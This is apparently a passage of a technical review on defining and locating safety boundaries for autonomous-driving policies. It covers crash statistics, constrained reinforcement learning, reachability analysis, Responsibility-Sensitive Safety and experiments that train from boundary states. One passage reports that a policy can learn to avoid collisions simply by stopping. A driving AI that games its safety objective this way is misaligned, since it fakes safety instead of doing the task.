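Cao and colleagues claim that incidents often occur in infrequent corner cases, but this claim needs more evidence than examples. They also mention "nearly 224 crashes" linked to self-driving and driver-assistance technology, which they say NHTSA reported in 2023 for a nine-month period. The document they cite does not support this. NHTSA's *Summary Report* on driver assistance (June 2022) gives 392 crashes, of which 367 happened between July 2021 and 15 May 2022. It excludes automated driving systems, which a separate report covers. Neither count measures how unusual the situations were.

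NHTSA's companion *Summary Report* (2022) on automated driving systems lists 130 crashes over about the same period. In 108 of them the automated vehicle collided with another vehicle, and 11 involved a cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. Where companies reported damage, it was most often at the rear, which suggests that many were ordinary crashes in which another driver hit the automated vehicle from behind. The automated vehicle may still have been at fault in some of these, since braking for no reason can also cause a rear-end crash.

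The two totals are not comparable because companies had to report an automated-driving crash if it caused any injury or property damage, but a driver-assistance crash only if it was more serious, for example if an airbag inflated or a vehicle needed towing. Teslas accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, according to Automotive Fleet. But a manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data learns of crashes that others never hear about, and the report gives no mileage for any company. The figures also date from a time when automated fleets were far smaller than they are now.

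To test the claim, researchers would need to know how often cars meet rare situations as well as how often they crash in them. Suppose rare situations make up 1% of all miles driven and 20% of crashes. The crash rate per mile is then about 25 times as high in rare situations as in ordinary ones:

(20 / 1) ÷ (80 / 99) ≈ 25

Yet 80% of the crashes happen in ordinary situations, so rare situations can be especially dangerous even though most crashes are not corner cases. Crash reports count crashes but not how much driving happens in each kind of situation, so crash rates can't be calculated from them alone.

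Under two of the definitions, the claim that the recorded failures are corner cases is almost automatically true. Any crash that was avoidable at some earlier moment must cross the safety boundary before impact, and testers count every avoidable failure as a corner case. Evidence could refute the claim only under the data-based definition, but the public record does not include the training data needed to check how familiar each scene was.

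### Crash rates against human drivers

A fleet can have repeated, well-publicised faults and still crash less often than human drivers. Waymo said in its statement on the school-bus recall that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). This matches a peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). Over 56.7 million driverless miles, they found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same cities, 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths, although the last figure is based on very few events.

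Unlike the recall reports, these crash rates account for how much the vehicles drove. But they are averages over all driving, so they do not show whether the remaining crashes happen in rare scenes, near physical limits or through ordinary mistakes. They also leave out most of the recalled behaviour. None of the school-bus events in Waymo's recall report caused a collision, so a fleet could repeatedly pass stopped school buses without raising its crash rate.

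A fair comparison would count illegal passes per encounter with a school bus, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same streets. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report does not include the figures. In the January scene in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, which suggests that the human rate is not low. That scene can't be used to estimate the rate, because investigators examined it only after a Waymo car had passed the bus too.

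## Whether the safety boundary can be located, and why safe reinforcement learning has no agreed definition

A single formula gives the safety boundary for a car braking in a straight line on a road of known grip. Traffic has many more variables, so researchers have to estimate the boundary with large computations or neural networks. Much of safe reinforcement learning doesn't use such a boundary, because the usual problem statement limits a policy's average cost instead of dividing states into those a car can survive and those it can't.

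### A budget for expected cost

The usual statement is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a cost with a limit. The cost might be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe one of the most popular versions, in which the developer looks for the policy that solves

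maximise E[Σ γᵗ · r(t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ · c(t)] ≤ ξ

Here r(t) and c(t) are the reward and the cost at step t, ξ is the budget, and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight.

Suppose the budget is 0.01 and a policy crashes in one of 10,000 episodes. Ignoring the discount, its average cost is 0.0001, well within the budget. A policy with 100 crashes would also pass. All 100 might come from one rare starting state, such as a short gap on a wet road, from which the policy fails every time. The constraint limits only the average, so it treats this policy the same as one that crashes equally often from many different states.

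A smaller budget makes crashes rarer but does not create a safety boundary. If even a few episodes began in states from which a crash is unavoidable, no policy would meet a budget of zero. Discounting also gives later crashes less weight. At ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, a crash ten seconds into an episode counts only 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

Rare crashes also make training harder. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that the safety signal becomes sparse as violations become rare. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 episodes, the training algorithm has only one crash to learn from in all those episodes.

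The expected-cost version is popular because it is convenient. The cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can maximise r − λ·c, where λ sets the weight on cost. The algorithm raises λ while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it once the policy is back under the limit. The developer needs a simulator that reports crashes, but no model of the car. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that such methods achieve safety "in expectation only" and guarantee nothing in states unlike those in training.

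Researchers have written the constraint in many other ways. Wachi and colleagues list seven common ones:

| Constraint | What has to stay within the limit |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | The average total cost of an episode |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | The average number of steps in unsafe states, with later steps discounted |
| Joint chance constraint | The probability that an episode enters an unsafe state at all |
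| Expected cost at each step | The average cost at every single step |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | The total cost of an episode, with probability 1 |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | The cost of every step, with probability 1 |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, varying limit | The same, where the limit can change, as a speed limit does along a road |

The same policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that 1% of a policy's episodes enter an unsafe state and stay there for five steps. Without discounting, the average number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.05. If the limit is 0.02 for both tests, the policy meets the joint chance constraint, because its probability of entering an unsafe state is 0.01, but it exceeds the limit on visits. It also fails any constraint that requires it to avoid unsafe states with probability 1.

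*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that many algorithms limit expected cost without guaranteeing that the system stays in a safe set. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead requires h(x) ≤ 0 at every step, where h is a function of the state x. This puts the boundary of the safe set at h(x) = 0, but if h measures only whether the car has hit something, the crash has already happened by the time the car reaches that boundary.

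### Four boundaries in one braking problem

When researchers do use a boundary, they may mean the edge of the safe set, the largest controlled invariant set, or a certified envelope, or the limit of what the current policy can handle without failing. These boundaries can be far apart even in a single braking problem.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle on a dry road, where it can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. Its learned policy brakes fully but takes one second to react. A simple backup controller brakes at once but at only 4 metres per second squared, and an engineer has certified the states from which it can stop the car. The table gives the smallest gap in which the car can stop with immediate full braking, with the learned policy and with the backup controller.

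| Boundary | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the safe set | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Edge of the largest controlled invariant set | 6 m | 25 m | 56 m |
| Edge of the certified envelope | 13 m | 50 m | 113 m |
| Limit of what the current policy survives | 16 m | 45 m | 86 m |

A developer who starts training episodes at 20 metres per second, one metre outside each boundary, gets four different sets of corner cases. From a gap of 1 metre, the car crashes after a twentieth of a second, so the policy has nothing to learn. From 26 metres, it can stop only if it brakes almost instantly. From 46 metres, the current policy stops with a metre to spare, and a slightly slower reaction would cause a crash. From 51 metres, it stops with 6 metres to spare, so episodes at the edge of the envelope are the easiest of the last three.

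The order of the boundaries also depends on speed. Below 16 metres per second, the slow-reacting policy needs more room than the gentle backup, and above that it needs less. The certificate covers only the controller it was calculated for. At 10 metres per second, for example, a gap of 14 metres is inside the certified envelope, but the policy would crash from there.

Cao and colleagues' corner cases lie on a certified envelope. Hao and colleagues use the limit of the current policy's feasible set, which contains the states from which that policy stays safe forever with probability 1. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates the region in which one policy is "endlessly feasible" (the last row of the table) from the largest such region (the second row). As training shortens the policy's reaction time, the policy's limit moves towards the edge of the largest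 region.

Hao and colleagues train a network to estimate how far the current policy is from safety. In the simplest version, a state's score is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, or 0 if there is never a violation. With ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, a crash 2.8 seconds away scores 0.75, but a crash one minute away scores only 0.002. The network's estimates are never exact, so they cannot reliably distinguish such a small score from zero. In an emergency-braking test, where a solver could compute a reference boundary, the learned boundary followed it over most of the state space, and the trained policy stayed safe from every state tested.

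### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Control theorists have a general method for finding states from which safety is still possible. They start with a margin ℓ(x), which is positive while the system is safe and zero or negative once it has failed. In the braking example, the margin is the gap. The value of a state is the best worst margin that the controller can achieve from then on. In the notation of Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, it is

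V(x, k) = max over u, min over d, of the smallest ℓ(x(t)) for t from k to K

where k is the current step, K is the last step considered, u stands for the control actions and d for the disturbances. The controller tries to keep the smallest future margin as large as possible, and the disturbance does the opposite. If V is positive, some controller can avoid failure against every allowed disturbance. The boundary is where V is zero.

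If K is far enough ahead for the car to stop, the value in the braking example is the gap left after full braking:

V = g − v²/(2b)

where g is the gap, v the speed and b the maximum deceleration. On the dry road at 20 metres per second, a gap of 40 metres has a value of 15 and a gap of 25 metres has a value of 0. A gap of 20 metres has a value of −5, because the car would need five metres more than it has. If the road might offer only 4 metres per second squared, the disturbance picks that case, and the value at 40 metres falls from 15 to −10.

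For systems without such a formula, a program works backwards from the last step, where the value is simply the margin:

V(x, k) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d), k+1) }

Here f gives the next state. The value is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the controller can reach at the next step. A car travelling at 20 metres per second on the dry road, with a gap of 40 metres, slows to 12 metres per second after one second of full braking, and the gap shrinks to 24 metres. It needs another 9 metres to stop, so that state has a value of 24 − 9 = 15. The present margin of 40 is larger, so the value of the earlier state is also 15.

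Reachability considers the worst moment under the worst disturbance, whereas the expected-cost formula sums over time and averages over episodes. One avoidable crash therefore can't be averaged away by 9,999 good episodes. The result still depends on the horizon K. The car 40 metres from an obstacle on the wet road hits it after 2.8 seconds, so a calculation with a two-second horizon would count it as safe.

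The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables. A program stores V on a grid and updates every cell at each time step. With 100 points per variable, the braking example needs 10,000 cells for speed and gap. Four variables need 10⁸ cells, which take up 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Six need 10¹² cells, or four terabytes. According to *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), accurate grid methods are typically practical only in fewer than six dimensions. Two cars, each with two position coordinates, a heading, a speed and a steering angle, have ten variables and would need 10²⁰ cells.

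One way to reduce the size is to split the system into smaller parts, solve each on its own grid and combine the results. However, the separate solutions may rely on control actions that the whole system cannot carry out together. When a car brakes for an obstacle on a bend, for example, one calculation could use all the tyres' grip for braking and the other could use all of it for staying in the lane. If the tyres can provide 8 metres per second squared in total, doing both would take 11.3. The combined result could then mark an unsafe state as safe. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, December 2025) analyses this error and corrects it by finding such states and recalculating the values around them in the full system. The corrected results matched the true ones in examples with two and six dimensions.

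### Learned approximations

Since 2021, researchers have also replaced the grid with a neural network. In a method called DeepReach, the network takes a state and a time and outputs an estimate of V. Training adjusts the network until its estimate nearly satisfies the reachability equation at many sampled states. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that DeepReach needs more data to place the boundary accurately as the system becomes more complex.

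Feng and colleagues train a series of networks backwards in time. Each network covers a short window and starts from the trained network for the window that follows it. Their largest test is an artificial 80-dimensional system with a known exact solution, in which one "publisher" variable influences 79 "subscribers". The learned value misclassified about 2.1% of the unsafe states as safe.

In a test closer to driving, two cars approach each other on a road partly blocked by a stranded vehicle. One of them has to give way early for both to reach their goals within eight seconds. The learned policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs from ordinary starting positions, a success rate of 99.7%. Two earlier methods succeeded in 2.5% and 3.5% of runs. However, a real oncoming driver may not coordinate as the two cars in this test do.

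Feng and colleagues also trained a safety filter for small racing cars. Its inputs are a 128 × 128 pixel overhead image of the track and measurements such as speed. In simulation, the filtered car never crashed in 50 trials, on either familiar or new tracks. Without the filter, it crashed in 56% of trials on familiar tracks and 48% on new ones. A physical model car then completed ten laps of a new track without a collision, at up to 1.5 metres per second. Cameras around the track located the car, because the position estimates from its own lidar drifted too much at higher speeds. The physical test shows that the filter can cope with delays and an imperfect model of the car, but the test left most of the perception problem unexamined.

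A method can classify nearly all states correctly and still get the boundary wrong. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on a 40-dimensional version of the publisher-subscriber system. MPC-DeepReach, which adds simulated runs to DeepReach's training, had the best overall accuracy. Its predicted safe set overlapped 98.3% with the set that its controller kept safe, and only 0.25% of the states it classified as safe were unsafe. The paper also compared the predicted boundary with the true one on 100 two-dimensional slices of the state space. MPC-DeepReach predicted the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 slices, and no boundary at all on nine.

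This is because these slices make up a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space, so randomly sampled states almost never land on them. Lee and colleagues' own method got the number of curves wrong on 27 slices, but 3% of the states it classified as safe were unsafe. A developer who wants training examples from the boundary might prefer this method, while one who wants a supervisor to stop crashes might prefer MPC-DeepReach.

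For most systems of this size, there is no exact boundary for that comparison, so researchers instead run the learned controller from states that the network classifies as safe and count the failures. A failure could mean either that the state was unsafe or that the controller made a mistake from a safe state.

### What traffic adds

Reachability requires a list of allowed disturbances, and in traffic the most important disturbance is what other people do. If the list includes everything that is physically possible, almost no state on an ordinary road is safe. An oncoming car two metres to the side can reach the ego vehicle's path in one second by accelerating sideways at 4 metres per second squared. Allowing for this would rule out driving on two-way roads.

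Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, assume instead that other road users obey the traffic rules, so their safety guarantee no longer holds if somebody runs a red light. While the car drives, their safety layer calculates every position that a rule-abiding road user could reach. It also makes a cautious estimate of the "invariably safe" states, from which the ego vehicle can avoid all those positions indefinitely. If the learned policy proposes an unsafe path, the layer replaces it with the closest safe one.

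Other designers have made different assumptions. Wang and Althoff's table of 29 earlier methods for automated vehicles lists four that guarantee safety for an unlimited time, four that guarantee it up to the planning horizon and two that guarantee it for a single time step. Three give a probability, two depend on a correct or simplified model, and 14 offer no guarantee. Two cars with the same brakes on the same road could have different "safe" states because their developers expected different behaviour from the driver ahead.

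Uncertain grip and measurement errors both move the boundary. If the car is travelling at 31 metres per second but measures 30, it needs about 4 metres more to stop on the dry road than it calculates. An undetected obstacle is worse, because the car then calculates the value for an empty road.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, define failure by combining the distance to an obstacle with a measure of whether the car is about to skid. A car that swerves around the obstacle but loses its grip has therefore failed. To avoid computing the value function on a large grid, they learn it from recordings of a real car driven at its limits.

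Legal duties are even harder to express as a margin. Waymo's cars passed school buses after slowing or stopping for them, and the violation had little to do with how close the cars came to a collision. An engineer could add the bus's stop arm to the state and make the margin negative whenever the car passes an extended arm, but every other rule would need the same treatment, including those with exceptions. Krasowski argues that safety is often more complex than avoiding collisions and that specifying it formally is tedious. If the specification is too cautious, a program may be able to verify only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at an urban junction.

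### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, replaces the unknown behaviour of other drivers with explicit assumptions about what is reasonable. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed it in 2017. For one car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

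or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car never brakes harder than b_max. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance that the front car needs to stop.

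Take the motorway example, with both cars at 30 metres per second and a response time of one second. If the rear car does not accelerate and both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the formula gives 30 metres, the same as the simple calculation. Now suppose that the rear car might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared before it responds and then brake at only 4. The distance becomes

30 + 1 + 128 − 56 = 103 metres

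The car following at 40 metres is safe under the first set of assumptions and far too close under the second. At 103 metres it would be nearly three and a half seconds behind the car in front, and other drivers would often move into the gap.

RSS is therefore partly a convention about duties. A car closer than the RSS distance has broken a rule of careful driving, but it may still have many ways to avoid a crash. Ruan and colleagues describe the formulas as intentionally conservative and say that traffic should be accident-free if every vehicle follows the rules. Their feasibility score leaves out the response time because the full formulas would exclude many avoidable near-crashes from their search for hard but survivable scenes. When both cars have the same speed and brakes, the resulting limit is zero metres instead of 103.

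The formula also assumes that the car measures both speeds correctly and that braking is the right response. Wang and Althoff classify an RSS-based method for junctions as giving no guarantee, because it assumes braking is always safe there. A car that brakes to a stop halfway across a junction may be in the path of crossing traffic. The distance formula also doesn't help with a stopped school bus, because with the cautious values above, a stationary car behind a stationary vehicle needs a gap of only 1.5 metres.

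### Whether an approximate boundary is enough

A developer may not need the exact boundary. A supervisor can use one that excludes some safe states, although it will then intervene earlier than necessary.

The usual training of DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, so it does not favour caution. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that the estimated value tends to lie below the true one. The developer controls how far below by choosing a safety margin ε. The paper proves that the exact solution of the changed equation never calls an unsafe state safe and lies at most ε·τ below the true value, where τ is the time remaining. A trained network only approximates that solution, so the proof does not fully cover it.

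They tested ConDR on two aircraft, one of which tries to hit the other. In the six-variable version, ConDR misclassified 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach. They then used both networks as supervisors, starting from states that an exact calculation had shown to be safe. Against the hardest adversary they tried, the aircraft collided in 7.8% of runs with ConDR, 9.8% with DeepReach and 16% with no supervisor. In the three-variable version, the figures were 0.4%, 4.0% and 21.5%. ConDR reduced collisions, but a rate of 7.8% is still far too high for a car, given that every collision was avoidable from the starting state.

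The margin also covers only modest errors in the model. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the other aircraft slower than the supervisor assumed. The collision rate stayed steady until the change in speed roughly reached ε, then rose. The largest ε they tried was 0.10, which covered speed errors of about 10%. The estimated boundary became less accurate as ε grew. A wet road can cause a much larger error, since it can halve a car's braking.

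Training needs less caution than supervision. If the true limit is 25 metres, episodes that start at 28 metres still give the policy practice in hard braking, and a few that start at 22 metres waste only simulator time. But a very conservative boundary selects easy states, such as starting 103 metres behind another car on the motorway, where the policy will rarely have to brake hard. Testing needs the most precision, because a tester can't call a crash avoidable without showing that the starting state was on the safe side of the boundary.

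### Definitions in use in 2026

Precise definitions already existed when Cao and colleagues called the definition of corner cases unclear in 2025, but researchers had not agreed on which to use. Papers from 2026 still differ, and the field has no common standard. Among those from November, *SGPC* (2026) limits expected cost, Hao and colleagues use the states that the current policy survives, and Lee and colleagues and Givens and colleagues use the reachability boundary. Ruan and colleagues look for failures between the limit of physics and the limit of one driving system.

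Researchers agree more within each group. Reachability researchers use the same value function but differ on how to calculate it. Those who limit expected cost share a formula and many algorithms. Wachi and colleagues observe that the field has focused on new algorithms and paid little attention to how the different constraints relate to each other. They show that two general formulations can represent the other common ones, either exactly or with a conservative approximation, so the variety is not mathematically necessary.

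The groups stay apart because limiting expected cost is more convenient than finding a boundary. Any simulator that reports crashes is enough for limiting expected cost. To find a boundary, a researcher has to specify the dynamics or learn them from data, and then choose the disturbances, the horizon and what counts as failure. Each choice moves the boundary, and for systems as large as traffic nobody can compute the exact boundary to settle which estimate is best.

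Jiang and colleagues combine the two approaches by using their learned reachability value as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process. The policy then incurs a cost before a crash becomes unavoidable, rather than only when the crash happens. But the constraint still limits only the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it while crossing the boundary in a few episodes.

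## Whether training near the boundary makes a driving policy safer

Starting training episodes near the safety boundary ought to help a policy handle hard situations, because it would otherwise seldom encounter them in training. Most experiments on this idea use small simulated machines or very simple driving policies, and several change more than the starting states. Cao and colleagues tested it on a cart-pole, a simulated quadrotor and a four-legged robot, but not on a car.

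### Boundary starts on a cart-pole

A cart-pole is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. An episode failed if the cart moved 0.9 metres from the centre or the pole tilted by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees).

The action was the sum of a simple controller's output and a neural network's correction. The network's reward at each step was

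V(predicted) − V(actual) + w

where V is the measure that is 0 at the target and 1 on the surface of the safety envelope. V(predicted) is the next value of V according to the linear model if the simple controller acts alone, and w rewards other aims such as saving energy. Suppose the model predicts that V will fall from 1 to 0.85. If V actually falls to 0.80, the network earns 0.05, and if V falls only to 0.95, it loses 0.10.

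Cao and colleagues compared episodes that started on the envelope's surface with episodes that started at random. In some runs they stopped an episode as soon as it broke a safety limit, and in others they let it run for the full 500 steps.

| Training episodes | Stopped at first violation | Failures, boundary starts | Failures, random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | 3 | 29 |
| 30 | No | 9 | 15 |
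| 80 | Yes | 3 | 74 |
| 80 | No | 0 | 46 |
| 170 | Yes | 1 | 154 |
| 170 | No | 0 | 85 |

These failures happened during training, so they depend on how hard the starting states were as well as on what the policy learned. To compare the finished policies, Cao and colleagues added random friction and mapped the starting states from which each policy kept the machine safe. The safe area was much larger after training from the boundary.

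### How many random starts could be saved

The random starts came from a box with positions up to 0.9 metres either side of the centre, speeds up to 3 metres per second, angles up to 0.8 radians and angular speeds up to 4.5 radians per second. Cao and colleagues say the envelope has the same bounds. If so, the box fits tightly around the ellipsoid, and we can calculate how many random starts fell outside the envelope, which their paper does not report.

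An ellipsoid fills at most 31% of a four-dimensional box (π²/32 = 0.308), so at least 69% of the random starts, or about 118 of the 170, should lie outside the envelope.

Failure was probably unavoidable from many of those starts. A cart that begins 0.85 metres from the centre and moves outwards at 3 metres per second has 5 centimetres in which to stop, so it would have to slow down at 90 metres per second squared, about nine times the acceleration of gravity. The boundary starts include far fewer such states, and Cao and colleagues give this as the root cause of the difference in failure rates.

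Hopeless starts cannot be the whole reason, however. When episodes ran to their full length, the policy with random starts failed in 85 of 170. Every hopeless start ends in failure, so hopeless states can make up at most about half of the box. In the runs that stopped at the first violation, 154 episodes failed, and roughly 70 of those must have begun in states from which some controller could have avoided failure.

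A likely cause is that the policy with random starts spent much less training time balancing the pole, although both policies had the same number of episodes. An episode that starts in a hopeless state and stops at the first violation may last only a few steps instead of 500. Letting every episode run to 500 steps removes that difference. The comparison is then 0 failures against 85, and up to 85 of the random starts may be hopeless.

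A fairer control would start episodes at random points inside the envelope. Even these starts would often be near the surface, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ellipsoid lies far from its centre. In four dimensions, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the volume has V above 0.8, and in six dimensions, 1 − 0.8³ = 49% does. Training from the exact surface might therefore have only a small advantage over this control. The cart-pole results support using hard but recoverable starts instead of starts drawn from a box, but they do not show that the surface is better than the interior.

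### A quadrotor and a four-legged robot

The quadrotor had to hold its position in a vertical plane. Its state has six variables, so an ellipsoidal envelope fills at most 8% of the surrounding box, and at least 92% of the random starts should have been outside it. Cao and colleagues trained one policy from the boundary and another from random starts. After 400 training episodes, the boundary-trained policy kept the drone inside the envelope in nearly all the tests that started there. The other policy did so in far fewer, and its rewards varied more between five repeated runs. Every test began with the drone at rest, so none covered the fast-moving starts used to train both policies.

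Cao and colleagues also trained a third policy from boundary starts, but without the simple controller. After 400 episodes, it failed to keep the drone inside the envelope from any tested start. They conclude that boundary starts alone are not an efficient way to find a safe policy, and that the network needs either a guide or more training. This policy also had a different reward, so the missing controller may not be the only cause of the failure. But an untrained network near the edge will usually make a mistake at once, so without a controller it trains on little except failures.

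For the four-legged robot, the "worst case" was a command and a road surface instead of a state on the envelope. Cao and colleagues trained the policy in simulation on one condition, walking forwards at 1 metre per second on slippery snow. The robot had to keep its heading within 0.17 radians (about 10 degrees) of straight ahead and stay within speed and height limits. The trained policy also kept to these limits in conditions outside its training, such as walking backwards at 1 metre per second on a wet road.

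Cao and colleagues trained a policy with a built-in controller on snow. It did better than a conventional controller and a network trained without any physical model, even though that network had ten times as many training steps. They then transferred the policy to a real robot. However, they did not train the same design on an easier surface, so the improvement could come from the built-in controller rather than from training on snow.

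### Boundary starts as tests of cruise control and lane keeping

In 2018, Chou and colleagues tested driving controllers by starting them from states on a safety boundary, the edge of the controlled invariant set, but did not use those states for training. They compared these starts with starts inside the set, which they expected to be easier. For cruise control, a violation was any breach of the specification, such as following less than 1.7 seconds or 4 metres behind the car in front. They counted crashes separately.

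| Test | Measure | Interior starts | Boundary starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PI controller 2, lead car brakes as hard as allowed | Crash | 43% | 32% |
| Cruise control, PI controller 3, lead car brakes as hard as allowed | Crash | 40% | 29% |
| Cruise control, short-horizon predictive controller, lead car moves towards 20 m/s | Any violation | 13% | 20% |
| Cruise control, Comma AI software, lead car moves towards 20 m/s | Any violation | 43% | 56% |
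| Lane keeping, PI controller 1, bends chosen to cause failure | Leaves lane | 38% | 63% |

A PI controller corrects both the present error and the error that has built up over time. A predictive controller uses a model of the car to plan a few steps ahead. In the first two rows, the supposedly easier starts caused more crashes.

The reason is how long the disturbance lasts. If the car in front speeds up, the gap grows and the danger passes, so a failure can happen only in the first few seconds, and a start on the boundary is the most likely to expose it. If the car in front keeps braking, the gap keeps shrinking, so every run eventually comes close to the boundary, and starting in the interior only delays this.

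The delay can even make the situation worse. The controllers aimed for 20 metres per second or the speed that would keep a desired time gap, whichever was lower. If the desired gap is two seconds, a car 20 metres behind the one in front aims for 10 metres per second, but a car 60 metres behind aims for 20. The more distant car speeds up while the car in front is slowing down, and it is travelling fast by the time the gap is short enough to lower its target. Chou and colleagues say that such runs tend to reach the trickier parts of the boundary, where few actions are still safe.

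Boundary starts were not always harder than interior ones. When the lead car's speed was moving towards 20 metres per second, PI controller 3 still broke the specification more often from the interior (45%) than from the boundary (36%). In lane keeping, where the disturbance was the road's curvature, boundary starts were nearly always at least as hard as interior ones.

Comma AI's driving software never crashed in the cruise-control tests, but it often followed too closely. In lane keeping without specially chosen bends, it left the lane in 0.2% of runs that started in the interior and 3.4% of those that started at the boundary. Chou and colleagues had changed one equation in the software to suit their simulation. The unmodified version left the lane in every run when their method chose the bends, wherever the car started. They used a simplified model of a car, so these rates do not measure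 how the software would perform on the road.

They also ran S-TaLiRo, a general falsification tool that searches at random for starting states and disturbances. It found a violation by the Comma AI software in 68% of its searches, but the violation began inside the controlled invariant set in only 51% of searches. For the remaining quarter of the violations, there was no proof that a better controller could have stayed safe.

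These results matter for training because the difficulty of an episode depends on both its starting state and how the surrounding traffic then behaves. If a developer starts the car on the boundary and then simulates gentle traffic, the policy is trained on little besides a quick recovery. To train it to handle a lead car that brakes for ten seconds, the developer has to simulate that braking, and can start the episode from almost any state.

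### Fine-tuning a driving policy on avoidable failures

Ruan and colleagues trained a driving policy on avoidable failures from the boundary band. They used CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator, and SafeBench, a benchmark with eight types of traffic scene and ten routes for each.

The first experiment measured how well the generator finds failures. Averaged over three driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, its scenes caused collisions in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for scenes from ChatScene, an earlier generator that writes scenes as program code. Each of the generator's two limits was also tested alone on two types of scene, cars running red lights and right turns. The collision rates were 75% and 74% with only the physical limit, 37% and 12% with only the limit based on the policy's risk, and 93% and 91% with both.

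The training experiment started with an existing policy and continued training it on scenes from eight of the ten routes. The other two routes supplied the test scenes, about 40 for each type, from more than one generator.

| Type of scene | Before | After ChatScene | After ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, driving straight | 95.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Obstacle, turning | 85.0% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
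| Lane change | 77.5% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Passing a vehicle | 94.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Red-light running | 75.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Unprotected left turn | 85.0% | 40.0% | 7.5% |
| Right turn | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Crossing negotiation | 86.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average collision rate | 85.4% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Training on either set of scenes greatly reduced collisions. ScenePilot's lead comes mainly from lane changes and left turns, while ChatScene's scenes worked better for both kinds of obstacle. With 40 test scenes per type, the average collision rates correspond to 23 collisions after training on ScenePilot's scenes and 43 after training on ChatScene's. Without lane changes, the averages are 6.4% and 7.5%, too close to tell which method is better with so few scenes.

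The policy received only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, its forward speed, its turning speed and whether there was a vehicle in front. Because the last was only a yes or no, the policy could not distinguish a gap of 10 metres from one of 30. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, a car can stop within the second gap but not the first. Without that information, a policy cannot learn where the boundary is, but it can learn to drive more cautiously whenever there is a vehicle ahead, and that may account for much of the improvement.

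Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of the policy for each type of scene, so the last row averages the results of eight specialized policies and doesn't show how often a single policy would collide across all eight types. They gave collisions extra weight in training by storing up to 200 collision samples separately from up to 20,000 other samples and drawing 20% of each training batch from the collisions when there were enough of them.

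The reported policy from each fine-tuning run was the saved version with the lowest collision rate among those that completed more than 30% of the route. Picking the best of several versions makes a result look better than a typical run, especially if the same scenes are used for both choosing and testing. The 30% condition is meant to exclude versions that avoid collisions by stopping, which a policy may learn to do if it trains for too long on such scenes. The reported policies did not simply stop, since SafeBench's overall score, which includes route completion, rose from 0.525 to 0.898.

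The comparison also lacks a policy given the same extra training on ordinary scenes. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *RiskStage*. They inserted a dangerous vehicle into reconstructions of recorded drives and kept only the scenes where they could find a way for the ego vehicle to escape. They then fine-tuned three end-to-end driving networks on either these scenes or the original ones. The networks fine-tuned on the dangerous scenes had 8.6% to 12.5% fewer collisions in dangerous test scenes.

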